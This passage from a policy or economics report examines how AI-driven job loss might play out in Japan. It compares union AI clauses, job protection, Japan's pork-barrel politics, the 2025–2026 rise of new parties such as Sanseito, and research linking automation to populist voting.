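Short-time work, the other German institution, is less promising for AI because it covers only temporary losses of work, as Japan's Employment Adjustment Subsidy originally did. The state employment agency replaces 60 percent of the net pay that employees lose when their hours are cut, or 67 percent for those with children. Germany has a separate payment for people whose jobs are disappearing permanently. They can leave their employer and spend up to a year in a "transfer company" that trains them and helps them look for work. Office workers whose jobs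 are automated by AI would need this second scheme.

### AI clauses in union agreements

Some unions are now negotiating about AI much as Nissan's union did about robots. In the German survey, the number of companies with a specific agreement on AI rose from four in 2024 to 31 in 2025. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack also found a rise from 2 to 12 among companies they surveyed twice, so the increase was not due to a change in the sample. But only about half of the works councils took part in introducing new technology, and only 35 percent took part in planning it. Nissan's union, by contrast, had a contract that required the company to present its plans in advance.

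German works councils have the most power over AI that can track employees. *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (CHRO Association, 2026), written for employers, warns that councils have binding authority over systems that can monitor performance or behavior. It advises companies to write agreements about categories of AI use, because agreements that name a particular product soon go out of date. The councils' power protects jobs only indirectly. A council can refuse to approve the monitoring and ask for job guarantees in exchange for its approval.

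American clauses more often address jobs directly. A toolkit from the teachers' union AFT (2026) reproduces a 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University that forbids layoffs "as a direct result" of using generative AI. Like Nissan's 1983 agreement, which banned dismissals caused by new technology, it is weak because the employer can give another reason. If enrollment is also falling, the university can attribute the layoffs to that.

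Another clause avoids this problem but covers very few workers. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* reports that seven employees of a Washington bookstore won a three-year contract in 2026 under which AI may enhance their work but not replace or displace human labor. A bookstore with seven union members had little reason to refuse, but the same clause would cost much more for a company that expected AI to do a fifth of its office work.

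The agreement at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider, is closer to Japanese joint consultation. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes how the company and an alliance of unions agreed to include workers' views in decisions about AI. By contrast, Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026) reports that two unions have brought AI into their contract talks and that an arbitration ruling shows employers resisting.

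None of these contracts binds a competitor without a union. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that even high union membership is sometimes not enough, and that bargaining for a whole industry can help. An industry-wide agreement would stop companies from undercutting each other by dropping job protections. That would be a big change for Japan, where unions bargain mainly company by company.

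### Job protection as a brake on adoption

Critics object that a company that cannot dismiss people has less reason to buy technology that replaces them. Kambayashi and Kato describe how people admired lifetime employment in the 1980s but later criticized it as an obstacle to recovery. Some economists argued that dismissal law had become stricter after the mid-1970s and lowered productivity by keeping workers in the wrong companies. Others found that the law had been fairly stable until at least 1997. If they are right, the rules were much the same during the boom and the stagnation, so the rules alone cannot explain either.

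The experience with robots mostly contradicts the critics. Japan adopted robots earlier and on a larger scale than countries where dismissal was easier. In Germany, Findeisen and colleagues found that works councils did not hinder robot adoption. Plants with councils bought better robots, though not more of them, and their productivity grew faster afterward. The economists argue that a company that has to consider the harm to its workers skips machines that displace many people for a small gain and invests in those that raise output substantially.

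AI could turn out differently, but it is too early to say whether job protection slows its adoption. Japanese companies have been slow to adopt AI, as the critics would expect, but scarce training and generalist staff could also explain this. In 2025, 28 percent of German works councils reported a dispute with managers about what counts as AI, up from 22 percent. Such disputes could delay some projects. *Worker voice and AI adoption*, the Oxford Internet Institute's description of a project on German works councils, calls the influence of worker representation on new technology "largely unstudied".

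The risk from new companies is harder to discount. A start-up has no surplus clerks, and it can organize its work around AI from the first day and hire only the people it needs. Suppose it raises output per employee by 9.1 percent a year, while an established competitor, reluctant to create a surplus of workers, manages 2 percent. If both start at the same level, the start-up produces 40 percent more per employee after five years. It can then charge less and take customers, which lowers the older company's sales growth and creates the surplus it was trying to avoid. The older company may then have to dismiss workers because of its competitor, even if its own use of AI never leads to dismissals.

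How soon this happens depends on the industry. Software and translation customers can switch suppliers in a day. New banks need licenses and deposits, new hospitals need buildings, and local governments have no competitors. In these sectors, slow adoption can protect jobs for many years, and customers, patients and taxpayers pay for those jobs.

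## Political effects, from construction jobs to AI

Protected jobs cost money, and in a democracy voters help decide how long the spending continues. Japan's public works kept rural builders employed and rural voters loyal to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the conservative party that has governed for all but about four years since 1955. The party lost some of those voters when its own government cut the spending. Yet Japan's long economic stagnation produced no national voter revolt on the scale of those that lifted Donald Trump in the United States and the radical right in Europe. That began to change in 2025, when a new anti-immigration party won one vote in eight.

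### Roads in exchange for votes

*The Construction State* describes an "Iron Triangle" of conservative politicians, bureaucrats, and the heads of finance and construction companies. Officials who directed money to builders could expect well-paid posts in the industry after they retired. Winkler writes in *Between Pork and People* that builders relied on the LDP to lobby for projects, and the party could expect rich donations and the votes of 6 million construction workers. Those 6 million were roughly the industry's whole workforce, so they cannot all have voted as their employers wished.

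Until 1994, most districts for the lower house, the more powerful chamber of parliament, elected several members. LDP candidates therefore ran against one another and could not win on the party's program alone. Noble (2010), in *The Decline of Particularism in Japanese Politics*, explains that they competed by winning government projects for their districts. Towns needed the money, because their own taxes covered only about a third of the services the law required them to provide.

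The secret ballot makes such a bargain hard to enforce, since a voter can accept the new road and vote for someone else. Catalinac, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2020) argue in *A Tournament Theory of Pork Barrel Politics* that LDP politicians solved this by making towns compete. Officials count votes by municipality, so a politician can see which town was most loyal and work hardest for it after the election. Suppose two towns have 50,000 voters each, and one gives the politician 31,000 votes and the other 30,900. That difference of a hundred votes would hardly matter if money were proportional to votes, but it decides which town benefits most if the top town gets much more money than the other.

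The contest works less well when towns differ in size. If a town of 80,000 voters supplies 35,000 votes and a town of 40,000 supplies 31,000, the large town supplies more votes but a smaller share of its voters, 44 percent against 78. Nobody knows which measure will count, so the politician has to offer more money and still gets less support. This could explain why earlier studies found that districts loyal to the LDP received no more money than others, or even less.

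Catalinac and colleagues tested the theory on about 3,300 municipalities over seven elections from 1980 to 2000. Moving from the bottom of a district's ranking to the top raised discretionary transfers per resident by about 3 to 5 percent in the year after the election. The estimate is typically three to five times larger when they don't control for each town's permanent characteristics or its past transfers. Even then, other things, such as need, explain most of the money.

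Tamada, in *Does the Majority Party affect the Allocation of Public Investment*, used rain on election days to separate the effect of politics on public investment from the effect of local need. Rain changes who turns out, and so who wins seats, but should not otherwise affect how much a prefecture builds. More seats for the ruling party raised investment in farming, forestry, fisheries and land conservation, but not in industry or everyday facilities. A weakness of this method is that wet prefectures may also need more flood protection. Kondoh (2008), in *Political Economy of Public Capital Formation in Japan*, adds that governments may have timed public investment to win elections rather than to steady the economy.

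These studies show that money followed votes, but it is harder to show that the money also won votes. In *Dominance Through Division*, which covers 1980 to 2014, Catalinac (2025) found higher turnout and more LDP support in districts where towns could compete. Electoral reform and municipal mergers cut the share of such districts from 91 to 52 percent. Catalinac attributes the difference in support to how district boundaries are drawn, not to the type of voter. However, districts inside one big city have no towns to compete, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between city and country.

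### What happened when Koizumi cut the money

Noble shows that as public works spending shrank, pensions and health care took a growing share of the budget. The 1994 electoral reform had made cutting public works less politically risky for the LDP. It moved seats from the countryside to the cities, so the party could no longer win a majority with rural votes alone.

The best evidence on the electoral losses comes from Yamada's *Geographic Income Distribution and the LDP*, which covers 1,798 municipalities. Transfers from the national government made up more than half of revenue in many small municipalities. During the 1990s, incomes grew faster in small municipalities than in large ones. Between 2000 and 2008 the pattern reversed, and income per head fell in most municipalities.

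The LDP and its coalition partner lost ground where incomes did worst. Between the 2000 and 2005 elections, 1 percent less income growth in a town was associated with a change in their vote share that was 0.68 percentage points worse. If a town's income fell by 6 percent, their share there would on average have been about 4 points lower, enough to lose many single-seat districts. Yamada accounted for population, aging, construction jobs and transfers, but presents the result as descriptive, not as proof of cause. With income accounted for, the cut in transfers had no visible relationship with the vote, so if the cuts hurt the LDP, they probably did so by making people poorer.

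In 2005 the party won a landslide anyway, because its gains in the cities made up for its losses in the countryside. In 2009 it lost power to the Democratic Party of Japan (DPJ), a moderate opposition party that promised to end the hold of vested interests and to spend more on children, education, health care and pensions. *Post-Coronavirus Populism & Japanese Politics (Part 2)* (Kato, 2022) compares the DPJ's rise to the anti-elite movements that followed the financial crisis in the West. On that reading, Japan did have a mild revolt, which ended when voters voted the DPJ out three years later.

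### Why stagnation brought no larger revolt

How much populism Japan has had depends on the definition. *Is There Left Populism in Japan* (Klein 2020) uses one common in research on Europe, in which a populist divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite and claims that politics should carry out the people's general will. By that standard, Klein found little populism even in Reiwa Shinsengumi, a left-wing party that a former actor started in 2019. Other scholars apply the word to Koizumi, or to Hashimoto Toru, a combative governor of Osaka, mainly because of their style. Such challengers did reach national politics, and Hashimoto's party won 54 of 480 lower house seats in 2012. But they attacked vested interests and called for smaller government, which is not what people who have lost secure jobs usually demand.

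Protected jobs are one explanation. Noble describes male breadwinners who were largely safe from unemployment and so had little reason to get deeply involved in partisan disputes. He cites the political scientist Otake Hideo, who complained in 1999 that the employment system weakened the economic divisions on which parties with distinct programs could be built. The high retention rates of core employees support this explanation, but it does not account for why non-regular workers also stayed quiet.

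People who lost out from stagnation seem to have given up on political parties more often than they rebelled. Ohmura (2025), in *どの政党支持者が最も富めるものなのか、苦境にあるのは誰なのか*, pooled more than 50,000 responses from 13 surveys conducted from 2021 to 2025. LDP supporters had an average annual household income of 6.64 million yen, compared with 5.61 million for people who supported no party. More than half of those who owned no shares supported no party. Ohmura cannot say whether hardship puts people off politics or whether something else explains both.

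Low unemployment must have helped, since Japan's rate never reached the 10 percent that the United States hit in 2009. But it cannot be enough by itself, because American unemployment was below 5 percent when Trump won in 2016, and Germany's was below 4 percent when the radical right entered its parliament in 2017.

Other writers stress equality and the welfare state. Buruma (2018) argues that Japan has remained a middle-class country in which the richest people are discreet. A commentator in Al Jazeera's *Why is populism so unpopular in Japan* points to pensions, health insurance and unemployment benefits that prevent dire poverty. Solís (2019), in *Japan's consolidated democracy in an era of populist turbulence*, only partly supports these arguments. Incomes at the very top had not pulled away as they had in some other countries, but inequality had risen to the average for rich democracies,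 and 16 percent of people were in relative poverty, the second-highest share in the G7.

Solís also reports that around half of people in Japan, the United States and Britain were dissatisfied with how their democracy worked in 2017, but only 9 percent of Japanese were completely dissatisfied, compared with 23 percent of Americans and 16 percent of Britons. The Japanese were tied with the French as the least likely of eight nations to expect that children would be better off than their parents.

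Rural transfers can explain the calm of the 1990s, when spending was rising, but not the calm of the decade after Koizumi's cuts. Low immigration is a simpler explanation. Radical right parties in Europe campaigned above all against immigrants, and foreigners were only about 2 percent of Japan's population in 2018. Some observers also credit electoral rules that make it hard for an outsider to take over a party or win a district. The commentator in the Al Jazeera article replied that if people want something, the party system will adapt.

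### The new parties of 2025 and 2026

The LDP and its partner had already lost their majority in the lower house when they lost it in the upper house in the July 2025 election. The LDP received 21.6 percent of the party vote. The Democratic Party for the People (DPFP), a centrist party, came second with 12.9 percent, and Sanseito, an anti-immigration party founded in 2020, came third with 12.6 percent. Sanseito won 14 seats. Observing Japan's *System in crisis* reports that support for the LDP in the public broadcaster's exit polls fell from 43 percent in 2022 to 24 percent.

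Sanseito's rise helps to test the explanations for the earlier calm, because most of the conditions they rely on had not changed.

| Explanation for weak populism | Earlier situation | By the 2025 election |
|---|---|---|
| Protected core jobs | About 80% of male graduates in core jobs stayed ten years | Same in the latest figures, for 2022 |
| Low unemployment | 5.3% in 2003 | About 2.5% |
| Rural transfers | High in the 1990s, then cut | Cuts long past |
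| Little immigration | About 2% of residents foreign in 2018 | More than 3% |
| Electoral rules | Mostly single-seat districts in the lower house since the 1994 reform | Same |

Only immigration had moved in the direction that would make a revolt more likely. Chai (2026) finds that both voters and candidates had become more conservative on the subject. Prices had also been rising quickly after decades of stability, and the main campaign issue was whether to respond with cash payments or consumption tax cuts. The German Marshall Fund's *Japan Also Turns Right* also cites LDP scandals and notes that the DPFP campaigned on raising take-home pay. One election cannot separate these causes, but it does show that secure jobs and low unemployment are not enough to keep such parties small.

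### Did the ice age generation vote differently?

If the new parties' support came from people hurt by earlier adjustment, the employment ice age generation, who were roughly 38 to 55 years old in 2025, should favor those parties more than other generations do. *第27回参議院議員通常選挙全国意識調査* (松本 and 前田, 2026) analyzes a postal survey that asked 1,866 voters after the election whether the new parties' advance was a good thing.

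| Age | Good or fairly good | Bad or fairly bad |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 61.4% | 13.8% |
| 30–39 | 60.8% | 9.0% |
| 40–49 | 56.0% | 18.7% |
| 50–59 | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| 60–69 | 48.8% | 30.6% |
| 70–79 | 36.9% | 43.2% |
| 80 and over | 32.1% | 43.4% |

Approval falls steadily with age, and the levels among people in their forties and fifties fit that trend without any ice age effect. But the question covers all new parties together, so it might not reveal a preference for Sanseito in particular.

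Exit polls give a mixed picture of Sanseito's support by age. The Diplomat (2025) reports that both the DPFP and Sanseito did much better than the LDP among voters aged 18 to 40. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, cites a Nikkei Asia analysis in which Sanseito gained significant support from people in their forties and fifties, and connects this with the ice age. Both can be true if Sanseito did well with most people of working age, in which case the ice age generation would be part of its support but not the source of it.

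Sanseito's early supporters were not especially poor. In Ohmura's surveys, their average household income was 6.43 million yen, compared with 6.04 million for all respondents. But only 163 people named the party, so the margin of error runs from about 5.8 to 7.1 million. Many of them answered before the party's breakthrough, and a party with few pensioners among its supporters will tend to show a higher average income. Supporters of Reiwa Shinsengumi, on the left, averaged 5.66 million. Low-income voters who chose a newer party may therefore have chosen Reiwa more often than Sanseito.

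Attitudes distinguish Sanseito's voters better than income does. A survey by the Asahi newspaper and the psychologist Asako Miura, described in the Japan Times, found that many former DPFP voters moved to Sanseito in 2025. *Populist Wave*, which uses a ten-round survey of 5,200 people, reports that those who switched trusted institutions less, relied heavily on YouTube and social media, and were more open to conspiracy theories. The research firm Yamaneko considers at least two thirds of Sanseito's voters to be "ordinary people" and only about 3 percent of all its survey respondents to be strongly committed to the party's ideology.

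None of these figures divides voters by employment contract or by the year they left school, and a proper test would need both. In a table by age, a 48-year-old man with a permanent job at Toyota is in the same group as one on his tenth temporary contract. The government evidently thought the generation worth courting. According to the Cabinet Secretariat (2025), in *就職氷河期世代等の支援について*, the government set up a council of ministers on support for them in April 2025, three months before the vote, chaired by the prime minister.

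The revolt then weakened. In the lower house election of February 2026, the LDP won 316 of 465 seats under Takaichi Sanae, a nationalist who had become its leader the previous autumn. Sanseito won 15, up from three in 2024. The result exaggerates how many voters returned to the LDP, because 289 of the seats go to the top candidate in a single-member district. It also shows that electoral rules still limit how much power a new party gains from its votes.

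### Robots and votes in Europe and the United States

Research elsewhere links automation to support for political outsiders. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political Machinery*, compared American local labor markets with different exposure to robots, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo did for jobs. Trump did better in 2016 where exposure was higher, even after the economists accounted for trade and offshoring. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election. A small effect would have been enough to change the result, because Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point.

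Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. A voter's current job is a poor measure of exposure to automation, because automation may already have pushed them out of a different job. So they estimated which jobs someone with the same background would probably have had before robots spread, and combined this with how easily machines can do those jobs and how fast the country was installing robots. More exposed people were more likely to support the radical right. Comparing whole regions hid much of this pattern, because the same region contains both winners and losers from automation.

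This method matters for the ice age generation and for AI because it counts people as exposed even if they never lost a job to a robot. An example is someone who would once have become a machinist, but left school after the openings had gone and now delivers parcels. The result therefore covers missed opportunities as well as layoffs, although it doesn't show which matters more.

Yamada's work on incomes is probably the closest Japanese evidence, but it does not measure robots. If automation turns people against established parties by making them worse off, there is less reason to expect the same reaction in Japan, where regions with more robots did well.

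### How workers react to AI

Japanese workers do not seem to see AI mainly as a threat. *Expecting Job Replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank of Japan's research institute, reports online experiments in Japan and the United States. Randomly chosen people received information about how many jobs generative AI might replace, and people in both countries revised their beliefs. In Japan, expecting more replacement made respondents more willing to use AI at work and led them to expect more investment and higher inflation. In the United States, it increased worries about weak demand for labor and about skills losing their value, especially among the more educated.

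The difference fits a country that is short of workers, where a machine that does a colleague's job may simply ease the shortage. The difference may not last if the shortage ends. The experiment also measured economic expectations, not votes.

A Keio University study, *The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention* (Yamada, Kursim and colleagues, 2026), found that Japanese workers who feared replacement were less engaged in their work and found it less meaningful. Overall, they were also more inclined to quit, but middle-aged workers held on to their jobs while younger and older ones became more willing to move. The harm to mental health was concentrated among young and self-employed people.

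The Keio economists estimated cause and effect using indexes of each occupation's exposure to AI and automation. This works only if exposure affects motivation and mental health solely through fear of replacement. Pay, monotony and career prospects also differ between occupations, so the true effect may be smaller than estimated. The age pattern is plausible, because a middle-aged employee on seniority pay has the most to lose by leaving.

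It is less clear whether fear of AI leads people to demand particular policies. *No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2022) reports three experiments with American workers. Telling them about automation convinced them that it threatened jobs, but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. The experiments took place before most people had used a chatbot, and reading about automation is not the same as losing a job to it. But the results suggest that people who suffer from automation may blame something else, as does the success of anti-immigration parties in regions with many robots.

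Team Mirai, the Japanese party most closely identified with AI, supports the technology. An AI engineer founded the party, which won its first seat in 2025 with 2.6 percent of the party vote and entered the lower house the next year.

### Fewer openings or mass layoffs

If AI mainly reduces hiring, as American payroll data and some Japanese companies' plans suggest, the political reaction will probably be slower than after mass layoffs. Laid-off workers know who dismissed them, live near one another and may have a union. The Miike miners had all three in 1960, but the closure of Nissan's Murayama plant brought out only a few dozen protesters. Graduates who are never hired have no employer to protest against, and many will blame themselves.

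Young people also vote less. In 2022, only 31 percent of people aged 20 to 24 voted, less than half the rate among those aged 65 to 69. A government could neglect the young without losing many votes, which may be one reason help for the ice age generation came so late. In 2025, their turnout rose to 43 percent, compared with 70 percent among the older group. Young people who miss out in 2027 would also find new parties already competing for their votes, which graduates in 2000 did not.

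Workers who keep their jobs can still be discontented. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer 2020), which used surveys that followed the same people in three European democracies, found that workers turned to the populist right because they felt they were losing their place in society, not because they had become poor. Lifetime employment would protect a worker's income but not the status that used to come with it. A 45-year-old office worker who keeps a job at full pay could therefore also turn to the populist right if AI takes over the skilled part of the work and promotions disappear.

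No election has yet tested whether AI has these political effects. The robot studies mostly concern factory workers, and the AI studies measure anxiety and expectations, which do not always affect how people vote. The ice age generation is the best precedent for a loss of job openings, and it did not form a movement of its own in three decades. A sudden revolt by unemployed graduates is therefore unlikely in Japan while other employers are still looking for staff. The precedent is much less reassuring for a country where AI reduces hiring, jobs are scarce and a populist party is already large.
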